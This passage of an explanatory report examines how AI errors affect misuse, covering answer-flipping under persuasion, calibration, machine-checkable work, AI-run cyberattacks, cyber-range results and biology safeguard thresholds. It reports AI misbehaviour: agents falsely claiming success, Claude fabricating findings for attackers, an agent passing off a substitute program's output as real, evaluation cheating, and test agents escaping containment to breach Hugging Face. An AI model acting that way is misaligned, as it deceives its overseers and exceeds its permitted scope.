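Ten-sentence arguments worked about as well on average as single sentences. Larger models were steadier within the Qwen family, but size didn't explain the differences between families. Llama-3.3-70B gave in almost twice as often as the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The steadiest model was open-weight, and Gemma, also open-weight, did about as well as GPT-5.1, so someone who downloads a model doesn't have to accept a less steady one.

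Attribution raised the rate for all seven models, by 7.1 percentage points on average. Agents constantly read their own earlier notes, so a confident wrong note might lead them to abandon a right answer in the same way. Criticism from another model carries a similar risk. When Nikeghbal and colleagues picked the most effective argument for each question from all seven models, the rate rose by up to 23.6 points.

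Under the review formula, a model with 90% accuracy that gave up 23% of its right answers would lose about 21 points, while repairing every wrong answer could gain it at most 10. An ordinary review would be less one-sided because some of the objections would be correct. The experiment started only from right answers, so it can't distinguish a model with good judgment from one that rarely changes its answers. Nikeghbal and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning, which might have helped them resist bad arguments.

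The results suggest that a novice can't test an answer by arguing with the model. If the model retracts its answer, the novice still doesn't know whether that answer was wrong.

### Confidence and claims of success

A model can be well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right, without that confidence helping users identify particular failures. For example, an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for the runs that fail as for those that succeed.

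The squared-error measure that Rabanser and colleagues used for predictability captures both qualities. For an agent with success rate a,

average squared error = calibration error + a(1 − a) − resolution,

where resolution measures how much the success rate differs between runs with high and low stated confidence. The agent that always states 80% has no resolution, while an agent that always predicted its result correctly would have enough to bring its error down to zero.

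A model can learn to decline most of the factual questions it would get wrong, as Gemini 4 Carbon did on AA-Omniscience. That skill applies to facts recalled from memory, and it may not help an agent report accurately on its own work.

Agents' claims of success have been poor evidence that they succeeded. On AppWorld, agents claimed success in about three quarters of their failures. If an agent does the same, completes 37% of its jobs and always claims success when it has succeeded, only 44% of its claims will be true, so the user learns little more from them than from the average success rate. If the agent completed 90% of its jobs, 92% of its claims would be true, but nearly all of that improvement would come from doing the work better.

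In the experiment with tampered tool results, agents also raised false alarms in over a quarter of the trials where nothing was wrong. At the rates measured there, if one trial in 20 had silently corrupted data, only about one warning in ten would be correct. A user who couldn't check the warnings would either stop for many false alarms or learn to ignore them.

### Work a machine can check

Outside checks can make up for much of this weakness. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language and usually reports the line. Tests run a program on examples with known answers. In mathematics, a person or a model can write a proof as small formal steps in the programming language Lean, and a program verifies each step. A bad step produces an error message at that point, so the model doesn't have to find the mistake before fixing it. The model can try again until Lean accepts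 the proof, and the user can run Lean to check the proof instead of trusting the model.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors. A specialist has to read those results line by line before anyone relies on them.

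A machine can also check proofs that are too long for anyone to read. In the weekly newsletter *AI #196*, Zvi reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Reading the longer version at one line per second would take more than six months without a break. Lean can confirm that such a proof proves its formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, which also takes expertise but much less time than reading the proof.

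Automatic tests make a large difference to what a user can get from an unreliable model. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a 2026 post by a METR employee, discusses 19 software tasks that would each take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. A user with dependable tests could rerun the model until its work passed, eventually finishing up to 14 of the tasks, but could depend on it for only four without tests. According to the post, agents had also done better than most people expected on some very well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a browser or a compiler for the C programming language.

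Developers also use these automatic checks in training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can score millions of attempts. Progress had not sped up in the same way on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that models take without external tools, although Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch cautioned that progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to verify either.

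Training on checkable problems can still help when no checker is present. Bengio and colleagues reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, rose from about 5% to about 25% during the first ten months of 2025. Models answer these questions without seeing the examiners' answer key, so some of the gain from training with automatic scoring must carry over to unaided reasoning. The main dispute is how far it carries over to work that has no answer key at all.

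### Work that needs judgment

METR acknowledged, in a passage that Witkin quotes, that automatic scoring of its original tasks tends to reduce the need for value judgments. The judgment tasks in its November 2026 update are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

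The evaluation task matters for self-verification because an evaluation is a kind of check. If a model could design good checks for unfamiliar work, it could get quick feedback on some of that work and improve its results by trial and error. METR's result suggests that models can't yet do this dependably in METR's own field. Scoring arguments is closer to noticing errors, since the model has to find flaws in reasoning that no program can point out.

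But models are improving at these tasks. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This seems to conflict with the finding that no evaluation was useful, unless the bar was lower than what METR's staff would actually use. Faisal reports that METR included few judgment tasks and mostly estimated how long they would take people, so the rate of improvement is very uncertain. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are much harder to study and especially to quantify.

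People's judgments are also an imperfect standard. The newsletter Understanding AI noted in April 2026 that people might disagree about whether someone had done a real task well. If experts disagree about an argument, a model's low score may partly reflect the choice of experts.

### Why quick feedback weakens the barrier sooner

Suppose a farmer follows a model's 20-step plan for growing an unfamiliar crop and learns only at harvest whether it worked. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, errors are independent and one wrong step ruins the crop, the plan works 12% of the time. With a new plan each year, the farmer would need about eight seasons on average to succeed. At the same error rate, a farmer who could test each step immediately and ask again when it failed would need about 22 tries at single steps on average.

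A programmer with a test for each of 20 parts can see which part failed, and each try takes seconds or minutes. A farmer whose harvest fails can't tell from the failure alone which step was wrong, or whether the plan was sound but badly carried out. Each attempt also uses up seed, land and time, while rerunning a program uses few resources.

The same difference affects training. Developers can have a model attempt a coding problem thousands of times and reward the successes, but they can't do the same with a harvest. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

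A model's unreliability should stop protecting against misuse earlier in digital tasks with quick, clear feedback than in physical ones. In those digital tasks, models get more training in fixing their mistakes, and software tools find many of the errors the models miss. In physical tasks, a person often has to find the errors, and a novice may not know what to look for.

### Cases that don't fit

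Quick feedback, even on a clear measure of success, can be wrong unless someone repeats the measurement and understands the variation between runs. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and METR had six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful verification showed their gains were random noise. The best training times were around two minutes, so a 1% improvement was worth about a second. Later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

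An agent can also pass a test without doing the work, as in the cheating runs that METR has to screen out. A check catches only the faults it covers, and if a novice asks a model to write both the program and its tests, the tests may repeat the program's mistakes.

Success rates also vary widely within digital work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents had a success rate of only 35% at launching model training, and they did even worse at writing the code that runs finished models. Both jobs seem well suited to automatic checking, since software should reveal many of the errors. The code for running finished models may be hard to write because it has to work with large, specialised systems, or because short tests miss faults that appear only under heavy use.

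The speed and clarity of feedback matter more than whether a task is digital. A propagandist can publish a post in seconds but may never learn whether it changed anyone's mind, while someone wiring a lamp quickly finds out whether it works. Computer simulations could bring quick feedback to physical work when they match reality closely enough.

METR's judgment tasks are also weak evidence about physical work, because people may never agree on the merits of a philosophical argument but can see whether a crop has grown. Models can also learn much practical knowledge from written records of past trials, without running their own. If better knowledge cut the error rate in the farmer's plan from 10% to 1% per step, the plan would work 82% of the time on the first attempt, even without self-checking. Slow feedback would prolong the barrier in physical tasks only while models still got a fair number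 of the steps wrong.

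## What errors did to AI-run cyberattacks, 2025 to 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to run an espionage campaign and had struggled with Claude's fabrications, which misled the people running it. This happened even though computer intrusion often gives quick feedback, which should make it one of the areas where AI errors stop hindering misuse early.

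### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned accounts as it found them over the next ten days. It judged with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

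Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It reported obtaining login credentials that turned out not to work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check all its reported results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The checking doesn't seem to have taken the group long. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, the figures were two to six hours and five to 20 minutes. Anthropic estimated that people did 10% to 20% of the total work, including choosing targets and making decisions, so checking probably took less than that.

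A novice would catch one of Claude's two kinds of error more easily than the other. A false credential fails as soon as someone tries it, but only someone who knows the field can tell that a supposed secret is already public. Anthropic thought that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale, but its evidence came from a well-resourced group with people who could judge the results.

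We also can't tell whether errors protected any of the targets. Most of the 30 or so organisations weren't breached, but Anthropic didn't say how many of those attacks failed because of Claude's mistakes, the organisations' own defences or the account bans. It didn't publish a count of Claude's false claims either.

Some security researchers doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic said. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when other users get flattery, "stonewalling, and acid trips". His complaint covers both safeguards, which cause the stonewalling, and the accidental barrier. But 80% to 90% was Claude's share of the work, not its success rate, and a model can do most of the work in an operation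 that usually fails, as this one did.

Tim Mitchell of the security company Sophos thought the group had used existing tools and replaced the person who would normally operate them with an AI agent. In his view, defenders faced nothing new but had much less time to notice an attack. This largely matches Anthropic's finding that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Anthropic estimated Claude's share of the work from its own records. If people did more of the work than Anthropic thought, Claude's errors may have been a bigger obstacle in 2025 than the published figures indicate.

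### Results on simulated networks

Researchers can count failures in simulated attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds imitation company networks called cyber ranges and records how far an agent gets through them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. A run counts as complete only if the agent reaches the end, so inventing a credential doesn't help it.

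In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished the range. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three times in ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished six times in ten. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to complete.

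If every step were equally hard and errors were independent, a model that finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts would have about 96.3% accuracy per step, and one that finished in six of ten would have about 98.4%. The error rate per step would have more than halved between two versions of the same model. But the steps are not equally hard. Under the same assumptions, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about a fifth of its attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and finished none of its ten. That may have been bad luck, since it would happen in about one in eleven sets of ten attempts, but the model may also have kept getting stuck at the same places. The ranges therefore measure missing skill as well as unreliability.

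Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model with a constant 45% chance of finishing each attempt would finish three or fewer out of ten about 27% of the time, and six or more about 26% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved.

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a harder range, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route in. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design.

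| Range | Model | Reported | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | none |
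| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The Zero Energy counts for the two Astra models come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The counts leave out one GPT-6 Astra run that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short. Even 12 successes in 12 attempts can't establish very high reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would do that about one time in 20.

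The pattern fits the earlier arithmetic on falling hazards, which showed that a single long task can go from nearly impossible to routine while the underlying error rate falls steadily. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last "a lot longer".

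Costs fell along with failure rates. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solution for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At $50 an hour, the minimum METR pays people whose work it times, $168 buys less than three and a half hours of human work. Someone who needed a solution only once and could tell when a run had succeeded would pay little extra for an occasional failure.

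AISI also found that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. Quick feedback encourages this kind of self-verification, because the agent can see from the network's response whether an idea was wrong.

### How fast reliable cyber tasks are getting longer

AISI estimates time horizons for cyber work as METR does for software. It uses small, self-contained tasks. Experts were timed on just over a third of them, and AISI estimated how long the rest would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability. Anthropic released that model in late September 2025, shortly after detecting GTG-1002, so the group was probably using models that were no more reliable. The group still got into a handful of organisations because its members could check the output and try many targets.

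In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raised the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to almost sixfold. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks.

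Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both of AISI's trends by a wide margin. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more on every attempt. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a 16-minute horizon would take about 23 months to reach eight hours, but Mythos Preview arrived after about seven months. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models had started a faster trend or were an isolated jump.

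The estimate for any one recent model is imprecise, because there are only six long tasks and AISI has few human completion times for them. The longest is 12 hours, so AISI can't use them to measure how quickly reliability drops on longer work. AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task. This keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. Without the limit, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

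Some apparent successes may not be genuine, though. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Results overstate the threat if they include runs that relied on shortcuts found only in the test environment. But an attack that works through an unexpected shortcut on a real network is still a success for the attacker.

### What a range without defenders can show

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, and an agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore said it couldn't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The result covers small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

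Defenders lower the chance that an attack succeeds because any step might alert them. Suppose each of the 32 steps carried a 3% chance of alerting a security team that then ended the attack. A model that finishes 60% of its attempts on an undefended range would finish only about 23%. The 3% is invented, since none of these tests measured it. An error that has no consequences on a range could also give the attacker away, and a second attempt would then face people who were already looking for the attacker.

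Zero Energy is closer to a real network because its machines have automated protection, but nobody monitors it or responds to attacks. AISI had also switched off one of Windows's security features for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A configuration mistake put the models further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without login credentials, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model could get in from outside.

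An outside evaluation suggests that AI is improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at other attack skills. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the AI security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short challenges that each tested a single skill. Astra's average success rose from Sol's 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

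Ranges can also understate the danger. AISI noted that larger budgets, better supporting software or a person steering the agent could all improve the models' results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Real networks also vary widely, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many live company networks. He warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

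AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, which isolates the effect of the models' own errors. On this network, errors did not stop the two newest models. Someone using the public versions would also face the safeguards and the provider's monitoring.

### Attacks on live systems in 2026

One long operation has succeeded on a live network without any person directing it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls 2026 the first year in which AI went from assisting hackers to carrying out whole attacks, although the consultancy sells cyber defence. OpenAI has said Astra took no part, so the breach didn't depend on the models that later solved Zero Energy.

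The breach shows that errors don't always stop a long operation outside a simulation. It can't show how often they do, because it is a single success with no count of comparable failures. No human misuser chose the target or relied on the agents' reports, so nobody had to work out which claims were true, as GTG-1002's operators did. The breach is also only partly relevant to the NCSC's 2025 judgment that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, which was about what attackers would be able to do.

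The best source of evidence about human attackers is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Unlike the report on GTG-1002, its account of cyberattacks does not list fabricated results among the attackers' difficulties. Most of the operations used AI to carry out or coordinate attacks, while people set targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

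One French-speaking activist, working alone, targeted 42 political parties, media organisations and other bodies and got inside at least 14 of them. That is at least a third, whereas a state-sponsored group roughly half a year earlier got inside a handful of about 30 targets. The activist's targets were probably easier, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models. But the campaign does show that an attacker can fail against two out of three targets and still do serious harm.

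Anthropic may not have mentioned fabrication because the models invented less. Some attackers had also built checks into their operations. One group re-tested its agents' findings before relying on them, and the lone activist used more than one model to vet them. Such checks are inexpensive, and they make errors use up computing time instead of a person's time. Anthropic may also have left the subject out because it chose its most notable cases, which would be unlikely to include someone who gave up after a model misled them.

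Nobody has published data on how often a model's claims prove false during real attacks and how much time attackers lose as a result. Such data would settle whether errors are becoming less of a barrier to attackers. Anthropic's earlier study of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 gives some indirect support for the idea that they are. It found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations, where one wrong result can spoil everything that follows. But the study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and had enough detail to assess.

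Attackers managed all this with weaker models than AISI was testing. Anthropic's cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. It found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and says safeguards make them much less useful for harmful cyber tasks. If errors had stopped being a serious obstacle for these attackers, that happened before models reached the reliability that Zero Energy demonstrated.

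#### Who benefits

Anthropic's cases support the claim that one skilled person can now do the work of a team, which is narrower than its argument that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The lone activist built custom software with Claude's help. Another group, based in China, targeted about 50 organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company.

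Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters group come closer to the claim. They often didn't understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the model. In 2024, the NCSC expected that AI wouldn't help novices work inside breached networks over the following two years. These criminals weren't novices, but their reliance on the model suggests that understanding each network matters less than it did. They could also judge the outcome without that understanding, because they could see whether the customer records had arrived.

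In most of these attacks, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. Anthropic also pointed out that harm doesn't depend on autonomy, and that people directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions. An attacker therefore doesn't need a model that can run unsupervised. If the accidental barrier ends when an attempt is worth its cost, it had ended by 2026 for capable attackers facing poorly defended organisations. If it ends only when nobody has to check the work, it had ended on a simulated network without defenders, but the evidence from real attacks is thinner.

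The same question arises later for open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July 2026, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the four-to-seven-month gap holds, open models will match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between about January and April 2027. Haigh expected this to happen during 2027 and advised organisations to treat any risk assessment made in 2025 or earlier as out of date.

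## Biology: the 2025 threshold decisions and the laboratory trials

Mistakes take longer to show in a laboratory than on a computer network, so a model's errors should hinder misuse for longer in biology than in cyberattacks. Even so, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decided in 2025 that they could no longer count on errors in biology. Between May and August, they released four models under stronger safeguards, largely because they couldn't rule out that the models would help people with few skills or resources make biological weapons. In a trial of 153 novices at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that summer, those with access to the leading AI models did no better at completing the core of the work than those with only the internet.

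### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold defines what a model must enable someone to do before the developer's safety policy requires particular protections. OpenAI's "High" level in biology covers models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google sets its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum ability each would require. Its first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons covers models that can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor", making that actor much more able to cause mass casualties than someone without generative AI.

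These definitions concern uplift, which depends on who the user is, what else that person could consult and what happens at the laboratory bench, so a developer can't determine it from a test score. The companies rely on indirect evidence, and their policies need a rule for cases where that evidence is unclear. Anthropic requires stronger protections when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the company hasn't yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, Google uses "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold that a model should reach before the Critical Capability Level itself.

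A rule like Anthropic's makes sense when the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let C be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, including the legitimate users they obstruct, and L the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model without them. If the safeguards would prevent all of that harm, they are worth having whenever the probability P that the model is dangerous satisfies

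P > C/L.

If the harm from a dangerous model would be 50 times the cost of the safeguards, a 2% chance that the model is dangerous is enough to justify them. If the safeguards would prevent only half of the harm, the figure rises to 4%. A company can therefore believe that its model is probably harmless and still be right to treat it as dangerous. Anyone who reads the resulting label as a measurement of the model's danger will overestimate what the company found.

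The rule also makes it harder for a developer to cite a model's errors as evidence of safety. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave unreliability as a reason a model could stay at the lower safety level. Under a rule that requires proof of safety, the company can use that reason only if it shows that errors would stop every kind of user the threshold covers, including persistent ones. That gets harder as errors become rarer, and the argument can fail long before errors stop hindering people.

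### Four decisions in four months

Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3, one level above the protections on all its earlier models. It had judged that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3, but had warned that the next ones might. Anthropic ruled out a need for ASL-4 but wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required ASL-3, and that it might remove the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed it didn't. Applying the protections early let the company refine them before they became essential.

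Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets out the measures in full. They protect the model's weights from theft and make the model harder to misuse. The misuse measures cover only CBRN weapons, and they target extended help with a whole project that goes beyond what a person could do without a language model. They don't aim to block single facts that anyone can look up. Small error rates compound into failure over a long chain of technical advice, so Anthropic was putting its safeguards where the accidental barrier of unreliability had been strongest.

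In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and work through a task with little supervision. According to Fortune (2025), it was the first product that OpenAI classified as "High" for biological risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI chose the classification because its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the High level, and it thought a series of minor improvements could together be enough to reach it.

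The agent gave wrong answers to 7.9% of the SimpleQA questions, compared with 4.6% for its predecessor, o3 with web browsing, and to 4.3% of the PersonQA questions, compared with 2.4%. OpenAI traced some of the SimpleQA difference to flaws in the test's reference answers. But the comparison suggests that general hallucination rates had little to do with the decision to give the agent its label.

Google followed on 1 August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning model that explores several ideas in parallel. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) confirms that the model reached the early-warning alert threshold for the first CBRN level. Google said it needed more evaluation to determine whether the model had reached the level itself. Because it couldn't rule that out, it added measures against misuse, including monitoring and the power to close accounts. Google argued that making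 a CBRN weapon would take a long time and many interactions with the model, which would give Google more chances to detect the attempt. A model's errors also help, since a user who must keep returning for corrections leaves a longer trail, as Musser's propagandist did by requesting extra drafts.

OpenAI released GPT-5 a week later and also treated it as High. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" of the level and that the main purpose of the designation was "organizational readiness" for later, stronger versions.

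| 2025 | Model | What the developer did | What it concluded about the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4 | Applied ASL-3 protections | "Not yet determined" |
| July | ChatGPT agent | Treated it as High in biology and chemistry | No "definitive evidence" |
| August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Added safeguards against CBRN misuse | Alert reached, more evaluation needed on the level |
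| August | GPT-5 | Treated it as High in biology and chemistry | "On the cusp" |

All four were precautionary designations. None of the companies announced that a model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons.

In 2026 Anthropic began using two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. It treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that neither had reached CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. OpenAI extended its designations to cyberattacks. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026, again as a precaution, and in September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at Critical, the level above High.

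### The evidence behind the decisions

Most of the published numbers come from question-and-answer tests. SecureBio, a non-profit, writes several of the best-known tests and tested GPT-5 for OpenAI. The human experts in the table each answered questions selected to match their specialty.

| SecureBio test | GPT-5 | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41% | 42% | 23% |
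| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 54% | 58% | 31% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48% | 49% | 32% |

GPT-5 and o3 both scored well above the experts, but GPT-5 did no better than o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier without designating it High. SecureBio's testers also found the two models broadly similar when they questioned them by hand. The timing of the designation seems to reflect OpenAI's growing caution about a whole generation of models more than any measured jump in capability.

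Companies often run these tests on a "helpful-only" version of a model, one not trained to refuse, so that safeguards don't hide what it can do. The two versions can differ in more than their refusals. The helpful-only GPT-5 scored 43% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, 11 points below the ordinary version. The tested version may therefore make errors that the product doesn't, or the other way round.

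Scores also vary a good deal with question format. In OpenAI's multiple-choice test of practical know-how, every model scored above 63%, the threshold for the top fifth of PhD-level experts. OpenAI also took 108 multiple-choice questions about faults in laboratory procedures and had the models answer them in their own words. It considered this format more realistic, and a person at a laboratory bench doesn't get a list of answers to choose from. No model matched the median expert's score of 42% on these questions. The two tests cover different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

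The companies also relied on expert judgment. OpenAI asked seven biosecurity specialists to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only ChatGPT agent, and they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. The agent came close to expert level at explaining and advising but did worse at carrying out tasks with tools, perhaps because of incomplete answers and technical glitches. Separately, SecureBio saw the agent fail to run a piece of specialist software, write a substitute, and present the substitute's output as the real program's. The earlier o3 had done the same after similar failures.

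The specialists thought the agent would most help graduate students and researchers, who already had laboratory experience and judgment. Less experienced users would still need practical skill. The specialists worried mainly about resourceful, persistent novices, who might get past the agent's wrong details. They thought these errors "could reasonably set back semi-experienced actors by months" and cost them thousands of dollars. This is one of the few published estimates of the accidental barrier in time and money, although seven people formed this opinion in a few hours.

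Google consulted eight internal and seven external experts, who estimated how much more likely an attacker would be to succeed with the model and how much time the attacker would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed in the first place, but thought the model would help substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process. Google gave these judgments and the model's general ability as the main reasons for its alert. Outside groups had repeatedly found that Google's earlier models did not give complete, error-free instructions. In Deep Think, the same groups still found occasional inaccuracies "that require expert knowledge to identify".

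OpenAI's and Google's testers found that model errors would still hinder an inexperienced user in mid-2025. Neither company denied this, but both had stopped treating it as enough reason to release a model without stronger safeguards.

### What question-and-answer tests leave out

Google described the knowledge in its multiple-choice tests as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. On that view, a low score is evidence that a model is safe. The companies lost that evidence once models outscored most specialists, though the high scores did not show that the models were dangerous.

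In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the paper on the Cambridge trial, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out that experts write the test questions in technical language, yet readers treat the scores as predictions of how much a novice would gain. A novice may not know how to phrase such a question, or what to ask next when an answer is wrong. The tests also leave out tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire by practice, such as recognising by eye that something has gone wrong.

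Scores reported in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* suggest that novices using AI models do worse than the models do alone. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions of the Virology Capabilities Test that they took, while novices with AI help scored 28% in a study by Scale AI's research division. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% without any human involved. The novices had older models, but o3, released in April 2025, had already scored 42% by itself, so they would probably have done better by copying a model's answers. All of these scores come from written tests, which involve no laboratory work.

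OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. Existing tests rely on charts and images that scientists selected for publication, and OpenAI thinks they may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (September 2026) reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

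The tests can also understate what a model makes possible. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or extra software might bring out abilities its testers missed. No test covers a whole attack. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, said in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information out of a model is one small step on a long path, with technical, operational and motivational obstacles along the way. She considers the risk from start to finish very hard to test, so researchers work from "snapshots" of parts of it.

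### The trial with 153 novices

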